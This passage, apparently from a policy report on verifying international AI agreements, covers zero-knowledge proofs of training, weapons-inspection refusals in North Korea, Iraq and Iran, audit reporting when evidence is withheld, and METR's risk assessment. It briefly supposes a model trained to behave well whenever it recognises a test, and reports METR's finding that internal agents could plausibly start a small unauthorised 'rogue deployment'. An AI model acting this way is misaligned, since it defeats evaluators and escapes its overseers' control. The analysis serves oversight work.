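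| Sensors and reruns | Meters measure power use, and a trusted cluster repeats parts of declared jobs | Yes, by refusing the meters or withholding the files | Measurements are imprecise, and some tests for forged records don't exist yet |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations, perhaps for a reward | Partly, by refusing auditors regular private contact with staff | A violator may involve only a few loyal people |
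| Staff interviews | Auditors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Yes | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | No, though it can try to hide | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Intelligence work is the only layer that needs no cooperation from the inspected party. That party can weaken the other five at once by refusing access, so they are less independent than they seem. They are independent only in the technical sense that a flaw in one, such as a chip, doesn't affect another, such as an interview. A treaty could reduce the problem by making refusal itself a breach.

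The layers that rely on people also protect the technical ones. To tamper with its chips, a state would need engineers to find a flaw and staff to exploit it, and any of them might report the tampering. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. The working paper warns that this protection will weaken as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

The technical layers are mostly unfinished. Flaws in chips are hard to repair after manufacture, so a serious flaw could mean replacing millions of chips. Taps and meters can be added to existing chips, but precise measurements might require millions of devices, one per chip. Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, although nobody knows how reliable they would be against a state determined to cheat.

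### Zero-knowledge proofs about training

Reruns require a cluster that both sides trust. A zero-knowledge proof, the idea behind the neutron test for warheads, would remove that requirement. The developer would commit to its data and weights, then prove mathematically that the declared training procedure produced those weights from that data. The auditor could check the proof on a laptop and would not need to sample, because the proof would cover every step.

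The developer could also prove facts about the data with ZkAudit, a system described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). The developer first commits to the data and weights and proves that the weights came from training. Auditors can then ask the developer to run further calculations and prove the results. In the virology case, they could ask how many documents match a list of titles.

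However, the proofs take a lot of computation to produce. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected measurements from earlier systems and added their own. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) gives figures for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further.

| What the proof covers | Model | Parameters | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Simple statistical model | About 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus about an hour for the commitment |
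| Training with a privacy guarantee | Simple statistical model | 41,000 | 100 hours |
| One step of training | Image classifier | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes |
| One step of training | Image classifier | 10.1 million | 14.7 minutes |
| One step of fine-tuning | Language model, training only a small set of added parameters | Not comparable | 17–31 seconds |
| One test result, with no training | Language models | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds |
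| One test result, with no training | Language model | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

At 14.7 minutes a step, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years. A model with a trillion parameters is about 100,000 times the size of that image classifier. Fine-tuning is more manageable. At 17 seconds a step, proving 10,000 steps would take about two days. Checking the final proof takes less than a fifth of a second.

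Liang and colleagues handle much larger models by proving how well the finished model performs instead of proving how it was trained. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor chooses some test texts, and the developer proves how well those weights predict the texts. As in a rerun, the commitment comes first so that the developer can't adjust the model to suit the test. But the developer sees the texts, which it wouldn't with an enclave, so the auditor can't safely reuse them.

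The reported times are also estimates. Liang and colleagues timed the main parts of the calculation separately, on made-up numbers, and added up the times. They used texts of 512 tokens, about a page each.

Proving that a model produced a given answer is much easier than proving how it was trained. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to answers from DeepSeek-V3, a very large model, though the computation is still heavy. Customers can use such a proof to check that they are getting the model they paid for, but it doesn't show how the developer made the model.

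Even a perfect proof of training would show only that the weights came from a particular file, and the developer decides what goes into that file. The developer could include the virology papers translated, encoded, or reworded by another model. A count of matching titles would then be zero, and the proof of that count would be valid. The developer could also start from weights already trained on the papers, so the proof has to cover the starting weights as well.

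With reruns, too, someone has to judge what the data contain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests several ways to do this on a trusted cluster, though none is reliable yet. The developer could trace a random sample of documents to their sources, and the auditor could look for unusual patterns of words or have an AI model read the data.

### What could work now

Harack and colleagues at Oxford published their assessment in July 2025. MIRI's is dated November 2024, and MIRI's *Summary* repeated its main conclusions in March 2026. MIRI believes that powerful AI built under current conditions would probably kill everyone, so it has a strong reason to want agreements to be possible, but it openly acknowledges that little is ready.

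| Method | Harack and colleagues | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections by people | Quick to organise, but not reliable enough alone | Could begin almost immediately if states allow access |
| Security features in today's chips | Could be put to use quickly on some leading chips | Basic versions will be available soon, but may not withstand a powerful state |
| New devices attached to existing hardware | Perhaps ready after several months of focused work | One design would probably take less than two years to develop and test |
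| New features built into chips | Several years, with no obvious way to prove that they hide nothing | Need better protection against tampering |
| A data centre that both sides trust | Possible within a few years, but still needs a plan | A "tall order", so work should start early |

Harack and colleagues differ from MIRI most in what they would do while the technology is missing. MIRI would rely on access instead, sending inspectors to count chips and install cameras. Harack and colleagues put more emphasis on hardware that protects secrets, because they assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work and won't welcome inspectors. They are optimistic about data centres, assuming five years of serious effort.

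MIRI's answer would be more useful to a government that needed an agreement next year, but it depends on the kind of access that states have often refused. Harack and colleagues' answer requires less of the inspected party, but it can't be used until someone has built and tested the equipment. Since both assessments first appeared, Gensyn's model and the Hawkeye software have made exact reruns more practical, though neither project tried to keep the training data secret.

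States could make inspections easier to accept by planning for them when they build AI data centres. Harack and colleagues advise against putting data centres beside sensitive equipment such as advanced military hardware. An inspector who came to count chips would then see little else. Keeping the two apart would cost almost nothing for a new site, but moving an existing data centre would be expensive.

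Inspectors could also visit during construction, as nuclear inspectors do, to check that the building matches its plans and has no hidden rooms. The building would still be empty, so they would not see the secrets a working data centre holds.

For armed forces that don't want to reveal where their computers are, Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centres built inside shipping containers. Inspectors would examine a container at an agreed place, and the owner would then move it to a secret location. The container would need monitoring equipment to report tampering without revealing the container's location. Inspectors would also need a way to know how many containers the state had never shown them.

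## What happened when weapons inspectors were refused

States refuse inspectors access only to sites the inspectors know about or suspect, since nobody asks to see a site that is hidden well enough. North Korea kept the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) out of two suspected nuclear waste sites from 1992. Iraq blocked United Nations inspectors on and off from 1991 to 1998. Iran delayed one visit for more than three years, and since June 2025 it has kept inspectors out of most of its nuclear facilities.

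Governments that refused weapons inspectors gave reasons an AI auditor would recognize. They argued that a site was secret, that the inspectors' information came from an enemy, or that a visit would be unsafe.

### North Korea, 1992 to 1994

North Korea's inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect in April 1992. The following month, the country declared that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and in a small quantity. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste from separating it.

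The plutonium and waste samples didn't match. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, compared them to two gloves from different pairs in a briefing to the UN Security Council (IAEA, 1993). The waste pointed to plutonium that North Korea hadn't declared, and the plutonium pointed to waste that inspectors hadn't seen. The analysis also suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, but it couldn't show whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

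Laboratories can tell when plutonium was separated because one form of it steadily decays into americium. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again. About 9% of that form of plutonium decays in two years and 18% in four, so samples of clearly different ages can't all come from a single operation in 1990.

The inspectors looked for the missing waste because it was much harder to hide than the plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

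In September 1992 North Korea let IAEA officials visit two places at its Yongbyon nuclear centre. They decided one had nothing to do with nuclear work. The other looked like a one-storey building with military equipment inside. Satellite pictures taken during its construction later showed a lower storey that looked designed for nuclear waste and had since been hidden by landscaping.

More pictures showed what appeared to be a second waste store elsewhere in the complex. Workers were covering it with earth. They also removed the road to it and planted trees and shrubs.

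The IAEA asked to visit both sites and take samples. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea objected that the sites were military and non-nuclear, and that the agency had relied on information from a third party.

Blix replied that the agency didn't care about the military equipment and only wanted to know what the rooms under the floor were for. He offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets, as long as inspectors could still take samples. He answered the complaint about outside information by pointing out that the agency's doubts had started with its own samples, and that it could hardly ignore pictures that might explain them.

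The agency first asked for an informal visit, hoping North Korea would find this easier to accept. After two months of talks, it formally requested a "special inspection" on 9 February 1993. Its agreement with North Korea allowed this when information from the state and from ordinary inspections wasn't enough for the agency to do its job. The agency had never used this power to demand entry to a site that a state hadn't declared.

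The IAEA's power to visit extra places had a weakness, because the agreement granted that access "in agreement with" North Korea. A dispute could go to arbitration, but if the IAEA's Board of Governors, a group of member states, decided that access was "essential and urgent", it could tell North Korea to act without waiting for the arbitrators.

North Korea offered more talks instead. Its atomic energy minister brought experts to Vienna and supplied some data about the reactor, but none of it explained the samples. The Board then met in closed session, looked at the satellite pictures and gave North Korea a month to open the sites.

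North Korea replied that it was in a "state of semi-war" because of a joint American and South Korean military exercise. On 12 March it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons.

On 1 April the Board found that North Korea was breaking its agreement and that the agency couldn't verify that no nuclear material had gone into weapons. Neither finding required proof of a bomb. The Board reported both findings to the Security Council, which in May called on North Korea to comply.

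North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty in June but still wouldn't open the sites. That September the minister told Blix not to insist on inspection alone and called the whole issue political, according to letters circulated by the United Nations. North Korea did let inspectors maintain their cameras and seals at declared facilities. In a document circulated by the United Nations (1994), North Korea argued that inspections need only show that it had diverted nothing since February 1993, which would have left out the earlier years that were in dispute.

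North Korea then destroyed other evidence, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. The agency wanted to know whether the fuel in the reactor was its original load, because an earlier load could have supplied undeclared plutonium. In May 1994 North Korea hurriedly removed the fuel in a way that made this impossible to determine.

Former US president Jimmy Carter visited North Korea in June, and in October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactors and plutonium plant in return for two new power reactors. It didn't have to let the agency check its original declaration until much of the reactor project was complete.

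The United States had made a defensible trade, accepting that it wouldn't know the full extent of North Korea's past nuclear work in exchange for limits on future work. The agency monitored the freeze for eight years, and the frozen plant produced no more plutonium in that time. But in 2000 the agency estimated that checking the declaration would take three to four years, and North Korea wouldn't discuss a programme for doing it. The deal collapsed in 2002 over reports of a secret uranium programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and reported its first nuclear test in 2006.

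Inspectors never returned to the building and never saw the buried site. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) reported new activity where the buried store lay, but it was too early to tell the purpose. Workers may have been uncovering the store to demolish it, or preparing to build over it. Either would make it harder to learn how much plutonium North Korea had made by 1992.

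### Iraq, 1991 to 1998

Iraq had much less right to refuse inspectors than North Korea did. After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and kept economic sanctions in place. The Council made the IAEA responsible for the nuclear programme and set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with the rest. Inspectors could demand entry to any site without notice.

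In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots at weapons inspectors who were photographing lorries carrying equipment for enriching uranium away from a military site. In July 1992 inspectors looking for documents waited outside the Ministry of Agriculture for more than two weeks because Iraq would not let them in. Iraq called a search of a ministry an insult to its sovereignty.

As a compromise, Iraq let in a team from countries it considered neutral, and the team found nothing. The original inspectors had left several days earlier because they no longer felt safe, so nobody had been watching the exits.

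According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Iraq also obstructed inspections by removing material before inspectors arrived, sabotaging monitoring equipment and stopping UNSCOM from flying its own helicopters.

UNSCOM could still challenge Iraq's account by comparing what Iraq had bought or made with what it had used or destroyed. The Washington Institute calls this a "materials balance" and credits much of its success to confidential information from governments.

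UNSCOM found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which is used to cultivate bacteria, and couldn't account for about 17 tonnes of it. Iraqi hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year, so the missing amount would have lasted them at least 85 years. In July 1995 Iraq admitted it had run a biological weapons programme.

A month later Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a huge collection of documents and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. According to the Washington Institute, Iraq cooperated well for several months, then began stonewalling again in February 1996.

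The revelations embarrassed Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's chairman. The US Department of Defense's *Why did UNSCOM Executive Director Ekeus agree to the sensitive site modalities* explains that UNSCOM had been close to accepting that Iraq had disarmed, except in biological weapons. UNSCOM then began inspecting the organisations it thought were hiding evidence, including ministries and the security services that protected Saddam, and these inspections led to more confrontations.

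In June 1996 Ekéus agreed on special rules for sites that Iraq called sensitive. Inspectors would secure the site, wait for an Iraqi official and send in a small team. Ekéus later said the rules allowed some delay but kept the site under control, because inspectors watched the exits and a helicopter crew watched from above. The United States and Britain disliked the rules because they seemed to give away rights that the Security Council had already granted.

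Iraq soon started calling some places "presidential" and therefore closed to foreigners, although the inspection agreements had no such category. In late 1997 it said it had eight presidential complexes with more than 1,000 buildings, according to UNSCOM's next chairman, Richard Butler, quoted by the Inter Press Service.

*Iraq Strikes New Deal On Inspections at Special Sites*, by Diamond and Leklem, describes how UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan ended a three-month standoff in February 1998, perhaps days before an American-led attack. Under the memorandum he signed with Iraq, inspectors would get "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access". UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's legitimate concerns about security, sovereignty and dignity, and the eight presidential sites got their own procedure.

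Diplomats had to accompany the inspectors at Iraq's presidential sites. The United Nations' *Report of the Special Group established for entries into Iraqi presidential sites* (1998) lists 20 senior diplomats. The visits took place from 26 March to 2 April. The Arms Control Association says 88 UNSCOM staff also went, led by an American, Charles Duelfer, even though Iraq had objected to American inspectors.

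Duelfer reported that the Iraqis had plainly cleared out the sites. Outside Baghdad, the inspectors found no documents or computers. The agreement had given the inspectors access, but after months of public argument they had little chance of surprising anyone.

In May the Security Council welcomed Iraq's improved cooperation, according to a United Nations chronology. On 5 August Iraq's leaders decided to stop cooperating, according to a White House timeline. Butler withdrew his inspectors in December, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and no inspectors returned for nearly four years.

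### Spies on the inspection team

Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence services had used UNSCOM's equipment to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military for three years. They had hidden listening devices in the system that sent pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras to Baghdad, and UNSCOM hadn't known, according to the newspaper's sources.

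UNSCOM had also run an eavesdropping operation of its own, with help from several governments, to learn how Iraq was hiding evidence. This served the inspectors' purpose, at least at first. But the security services that helped hide weapons documents also guarded Saddam, so an intercepted conversation might reveal something about either job. The bombing in December 1998 hit many of those services' buildings.

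Scott Ritter, an American who had led some of the most confrontational inspections, resigned in August 1998. According to the Washington Institute's summary of a talk he gave afterwards, he argued that American policy had changed UNSCOM's mission and corrupted the inspection process.

Iraq was therefore right that an enemy could learn its military secrets through the inspectors and that it couldn't rely on UNSCOM to prevent this, so some of its refusals may have been sincere. But Iraq had been hiding lorries full of nuclear equipment since 1991, years before the reported American operation began around 1996.

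Closing the palaces also did not stop the eavesdropping, because the devices were in a camera network that Iraq had already accepted. To prevent it, Iraq would have needed the right to examine the inspectors' equipment. An AI developer worried about spying could ask to take apart a copy of any device that an auditor wants to install, as Britain and Norway planned for their warhead detector. The developer would then have less reason to keep the auditor out of the building.

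### Why Iraq obstructed inspectors when it had no weapons left

After the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, their Iraq Survey Group searched the country for weapons. Duelfer, who had led the inspectors through the palaces, wrote its main report in 2004. The group found some old chemical shells but no stockpiles. Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons in 1991 and hadn't kept good enough records to prove it later.

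Duelfer concluded that Saddam wanted the sanctions lifted but also wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. Saddam told an FBI interviewer in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he refused inspections. He thought inspectors would have shown Iran where an attack would do the most damage.

The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer offered another explanation in 2020. She argued that Iraq's leaders couldn't decide how much to admit about the past, because each admission brought more demands and proved that they had lied before. Saddam also had trouble controlling his officials. Some went on hiding things after he had ordered them to cooperate, partly because they feared punishment for revealing too much.

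Both explanations could be true at different times. Either way, people who treated the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons were wrong. Their mistake was understandable, since Iraq had lied about its biological programme for four years. Kamil had told inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, but the documents revealed after his defection gave them good reason to doubt anything an Iraqi official said.

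A developer could innocently end up in the same position. If it deletes a dangerous checkpoint without recording the deletion in front of a witness, it may be unable to prove the deletion to an auditor who later learns that the checkpoint existed.

### Iran and the building at Parchin

Parchin is a military complex near Tehran. IAEA inspectors visited it twice in 2005 and found no nuclear material in their samples. The agency later received information that Iran had installed a large steel chamber in a building they had not visited, for explosives tests that could help design a nuclear weapon. In early 2012 the agency asked to see that building.

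Iran refused to let inspectors into Parchin because it was a conventional military site they had already visited. It also claimed that the new information was false and came from hostile governments, and complained that the agency wouldn't show it the original documents. Iran would discuss a visit only as part of a broader agreement on how to settle every open question.

Soon after the request, satellite pictures showed workers demolishing nearby structures, removing soil and later laying asphalt. Iran described this as ordinary construction.

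In July 2015, when Iran signed a nuclear deal with six major powers, it also made a confidential arrangement with the IAEA about Parchin. That September, Iranian technicians wiped surfaces in a building there to collect samples while the agency monitored them. Iranian officials said no inspectors had been present. Yukiya Amano, the agency's director general, visited the building and found it empty and recently renovated.

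Critics objected that a suspect was collecting the evidence against itself. A technician could avoid the most contaminated spot or swap a sample, and because the arrangement was secret, outsiders couldn't judge how well the agency had guarded against this. The critics also worried that other states would ask for the same treatment. Amano answered that the agency had set the procedure and could vouch for the samples.

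The samples contained two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to prove that anyone had used nuclear material there. In December 2015 the agency reported that the evidence didn't support Iran's claim that it had used the building to store chemicals for making explosives. It added that Iran's work at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined the agency's ability to verify anything.

The critics had a point, but the delay probably did more damage than the choice of who took the samples, because no inspector could have sampled soil that had been gone for three years.

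The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, with some activities continuing until 2009. The agency's Board of Governors then ended its consideration of the matter, which let the nuclear deal go ahead. Iran still cites that decision when anyone raises its past nuclear work.

### Iran's undeclared sites after 2019

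The file didn't stay closed for long. In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of Iranian nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. In 2019 IAEA inspectors took samples at another warehouse, which Iran had never declared as a nuclear site, and found particles of processed uranium.

In January 2020 the agency asked to visit two more undeclared sites. Iran refused, arguing that it didn't have to answer allegations based on stolen or invented intelligence. Iran let inspectors in that August and September, after the Board criticized it in a June resolution. Samples from both sites contained uranium particles, even though Iran's suspected work there dated from the early 2000s or before.

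Iran's explanations didn't satisfy the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Crisis Group quotes the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, telling the Board that the questions about four undeclared sites were unresolved "after some two years".

Iran also reduced the IAEA's monitoring at its declared sites. It limited inspections in February 2021, after the United States had left the 2015 deal, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment that the deal had required. As a result, the agency no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making to enrich uranium. The IAEA (2025) says it will be impossible to restore that knowledge.

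On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement by failing to cooperate fully over the undeclared sites since 2019. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June.

### No access to the bombed facilities

The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its staff for safety. In July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The dispute since then has been about when inspectors can return and what Iran must tell them in the meantime.

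The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began. That would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, but it can't confirm that or say where the rest is.

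Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on steps for resuming inspections. IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran* quotes Grossi telling the Board that November that Iran had since opened almost all of the undamaged facilities in Tehran. Iran didn't open the bombed sites. When the Board passed a resolution on 20 November demanding more information, Iran ended the Cairo agreement. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, blamed the resolution for disrupting cooperation.

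In February 2026 the agency saw regular traffic in satellite pictures of a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its enriched uranium, and asked to inspect the tunnels. It also asked about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant in June 2025 and inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing prevented the visit. The agency didn't know exactly where the plant was.

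Iran replied that both places had come under attack and that normal inspections were impossible. The agency offered to begin by reviewing the plant's design in an office in Tehran. This would have met the safety objection, at least for that step, but Iran didn't accept. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

In September, Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued to the Board that no country could open its facilities during a war, and that the agency had itself withdrawn for the same reason (Najafi 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). He cited rules of treaty law that can suspend an obligation when unforeseen events make it impossible to perform. He also insisted that Iran had never suspended its obligations, which is hard to reconcile with the law of July 2025.

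The safety argument is strong for a ruined enrichment plant that might be bombed again, but weaker elsewhere. The June report lists 13 declared facilities that the 2025 attacks didn't affect, and Iran could have sent written information about its uranium without admitting inspectors. Iran also let inspectors into the Bushehr nuclear power plant on 1–3 June 2026, although it had reported attacks on the site four times that March and April.

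Iran may have another reason for its silence. It has told the agency that normal inspections would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations", and a report that located the uranium could help Iran's enemies target it. The agency can keep such details confidential, but its June report became public six days after it was dated. Saddam had feared the same kind of exposure. Unlike Iraq in 1998, Iran is known to have had the material inspectors are looking for.

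Najafi also argued that the agency had never reported the diversion of even "one gram" of nuclear material. That may be true, but the Board had accused Iran of failing to cooperate, and had found that the agency couldn't verify whether any material had been diverted. A party that keeps inspectors away can't answer that charge by pointing out that they found nothing.

Under its rules, the Board's finding required it to report Iran to the Security Council, but it put this off at meeting after meeting for more than a year. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States argued that the Board's patience had brought no improvement. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran.

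Russia and China voted against the IAEA board's referral of Iran to the UN Security Council, where they can veto any new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

Inspectors returned to Bushehr that month but got no further. In a report on 13 November, Grossi urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards readmitting them (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). According to a Reuters account of the same report, relayed in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026), the agency was "increasingly concerned" about the new Isfahan plant, which no inspector had ever seen.

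### Evidence, delay and enforcement

Inspectors could contest these refusals because they had evidence outside the inspected state's control. With only North Korea's account, the IAEA would have had no answer to the claim that the waste sites were military. The samples raised a specific question, and the satellite pictures showed where inspectors could look for the answer.

An AI auditor who relies on the developer for every file is in a much weaker position. Outside evidence could come from chip sales, electricity use, former employees or the behaviour of the public model. If sales records show more chips than the company's logs account for, the auditor can ask about the rest without having to show that the company is dishonest.

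Evidence from a rival government or company needs more care, because the rival may have invented it or may want the inspection for its own purposes. The IAEA handled this best in North Korea, where it had found discrepancies in the country's plutonium declaration from its own samples before anyone gave it satellite images.

The inspected states usually offered an alternative to immediate access, such as talks, a different team or a visit under special rules. Some of these offers were reasonable, but inspectors lost time negotiating.

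| Place | Request | Entry | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buried waste site, North Korea | Late 1992 | Never | Farmers occasionally used the land, and activity of unclear purpose began there in 2023 |
| Ministry of Agriculture, Iraq | July 1992 | About three weeks later | Nobody watched the exits for several days |
| Building at Parchin, Iran | Early 2012 | September 2015 | Workers removed soil and renovated the building |
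| Two undeclared sites, Iran | January 2020 | August and September 2020 | Uranium particles survived |
| Bombed enrichment plants, Iran | After June 2025 | Not by mid-November 2026 | The agency lost track of the uranium |

How much a delay matters depends on how long the evidence lasts. Uranium particles can survive for decades, so a seven-month delay made little difference at the two undeclared sites. Documents and training logs can be destroyed in an afternoon. An auditor who agrees to negotiate over access should first get the developer to preserve the files and deposit cryptographic commitments to them.

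In all three disputes, the inspectors could report a refusal but couldn't punish it. Punishment was up to governments, which had other concerns. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on the day it found a violation, but took almost 15 months to do the same with Iran. The Council put far more pressure on Iraq, with sanctions and the threat of bombing, and this gained inspectors some access. The pressure weakened as Council members disagreed about how long to keep it up.

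The European Commission is in a stronger position than the IAEA because it can fine an AI developer for withholding information without first winning a vote among governments. An international AI treaty would probably depend on its members to act on a refusal, as the IAEA does. The treaty could require inspectors to report any unresolved refusal to every member after a fixed number of days, so that no vote could delay the report, but governments would still have to agree on a response.

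## Drawing and reporting a conclusion when evidence stays closed

When a developer refuses access and nobody can compel the developer to grant it, the auditor still has to decide how suspicious to be and what to tell readers. A refusal is some evidence of wrongdoing, because violators have more reason to refuse. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on how often innocent developers would also refuse.

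### How much a refusal proves

Suppose 100 of 1,000 developers have broken a rule about training data, and an auditor asks all of them for their training records. Ninety of the violators refuse. So do 270 of the 900 compliant developers, because the records contain trade secrets. Violators make up 90 of the 360 refusals, so a refusal raises the probability of a violation from 10% to 25%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for a single developer. It divides the probability that a developer is a violator and refuses by the probability that any developer refuses:

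(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 25%

Now the auditor offers to search the records in a secure enclave and take away only the number of matches. Violators still refuse 90% of the time, because the search would expose them, but only 2% of compliant developers refuse, because the offer removes their usual reason for doing so. That makes 90 refusals from violators and 18 from compliant developers, so the probability of a violation after a refusal is 83%.

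The offer has this effect only if the search is good enough to catch a violator. If the search were so weak that just 20% of violators refused it, a refusal would raise the probability of a violation from 10% to only 53%, and acceptance would lower it only to about 8%. With the stronger search, acceptance lowers it to about 1% before anyone has looked at the results.

The protection also has to convince the developer. Researchers have broken secure enclaves, and attackers have stolen an access key from METR, so a careful company might refuse an offer that the auditor considers safe. If 10% of compliant developers refused, the 83% would drop to 50%. An auditor should therefore ask what is wrong with the protection and try to fix it before drawing a conclusion from a refusal.

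These percentages are invented, and an auditor in a real case would have to estimate them. The best guide is probably how other developers responded to the same offer. If nine similar companies accepted it, a refusal by the tenth is more suspicious.

Sometimes a refusal is no evidence of a violation. If a government forbids every developer to admit foreign evaluators, violators and compliant developers refuse equally often, and the probability of a violation stays at 10%. A party may also be hiding something other than the suspected violation, as Iraq did when it obstructed inspectors partly to conceal its weakness from Iran.

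Auditors can also easily count the same refusal twice. If a second refusal were independent of the first, it would raise the probability from 25% to 50%. But a company with a blanket policy against sharing training records will refuse every such request, so its second refusal adds no information.

An 83% probability that a refusing developer has committed a violation is a good reason to investigate further. But about one such developer in six has done nothing wrong, so an auditor who reported a violation would be claiming more than they know.

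### How financial auditors report missing evidence

Financial auditors call it a scope limitation when they can't obtain enough evidence for a conclusion, and they have long had rules for it. *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, as published by South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, sets out what the auditor must do.

The auditor first asks the company's managers to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor tells the board (unless the board and the managers are the same people) and looks for another way to get the evidence. For example, an auditor kept out of a warehouse might be able to work out the stock from delivery and sales records. If the alternative gives enough evidence, the auditor has no scope limitation to report.

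If it doesn't, the auditor considers what errors might have gone undetected. Errors are material if they are big enough to matter to readers. They are pervasive if they could extend beyond particular items in the accounts, affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concern a disclosure that readers need to understand the accounts. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) keeps this definition.

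| Possible undetected errors | What the auditor does | What the auditor must tell others |
|---|---|---|
| Material but not pervasive | Gives a qualified opinion | The accounts are fair "except for the possible effects of" the missing evidence |
| Material and pervasive | Withdraws, if the law allows it and it is practicable | The board must hear about any errors already found; regulators or owners may have to be told too |
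| Material and pervasive, but the auditor can't withdraw | Gives a disclaimer of opinion | The auditor has no opinion on the accounts, and why |

An auditor gives an adverse opinion after obtaining enough evidence to conclude that errors are widespread, never because of missing evidence alone. Under the standard, managers' restrictions on evidence can still raise the auditor's assessment of fraud risk, but they do not count as a finding.

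The standard doesn't let an auditor soften a qualified opinion with the phrase "subject to", because readers might overlook the qualification. The report must also explain why the evidence was unavailable. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole can't approve part of them in the same report under the same accounting rules. The auditor also normally can't add a section on the most important matters in the audit, since that could make the accounts seem more credible than they are. An AI auditor who disclaimed an opinion and then published extensive favourable test results would create the same problem.

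### An AI audit without the training data

Suppose a developer withholds a model's training data but claims that it contains no virology papers. The developer also makes four other claims, about the amount of computing used, the results of dangerous-capability tests, the security of the weights and the reporting of incidents.

If an enclave search gives the auditor enough evidence about the virology papers, the auditor can report on all five claims as usual. If there is no search but the other four claims rest on separate evidence, a qualified opinion is appropriate, in which the auditor approves those four and says that the virology claim remains unchecked.

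The missing data could affect the other claims, though. The developer might have trained the model on the test questions, which would make the good test results mean little, or trained it to behave well whenever it recognised a test. If the auditor can't rule out these possibilities with their own test questions, the gap may be pervasive, and the auditor should disclaim an opinion or withdraw. If the audit covered only the virology claim, the auditor would have nothing left to approve.

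Accountants can usually judge materiality in money, but AI auditors have no such common measure. Fifty virology papers are a tiny share of a training set, but they might still matter a great deal. The auditor and the people who will rely on the report should therefore agree on how large a gap in the evidence they can tolerate before either knows what the developer will withhold.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

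METR had to decide how to report closed evidence from four competitors at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't make it highly robust against attempts to stop it.

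METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report METR then wrote. They received a draft of it a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

The report opens with a statement summarizing the redactions for all four companies, similar to the one METR later used in its Hugging Face report. Readers can't check the statement, but it makes a specific claim that would damage METR if it turned out to be false.

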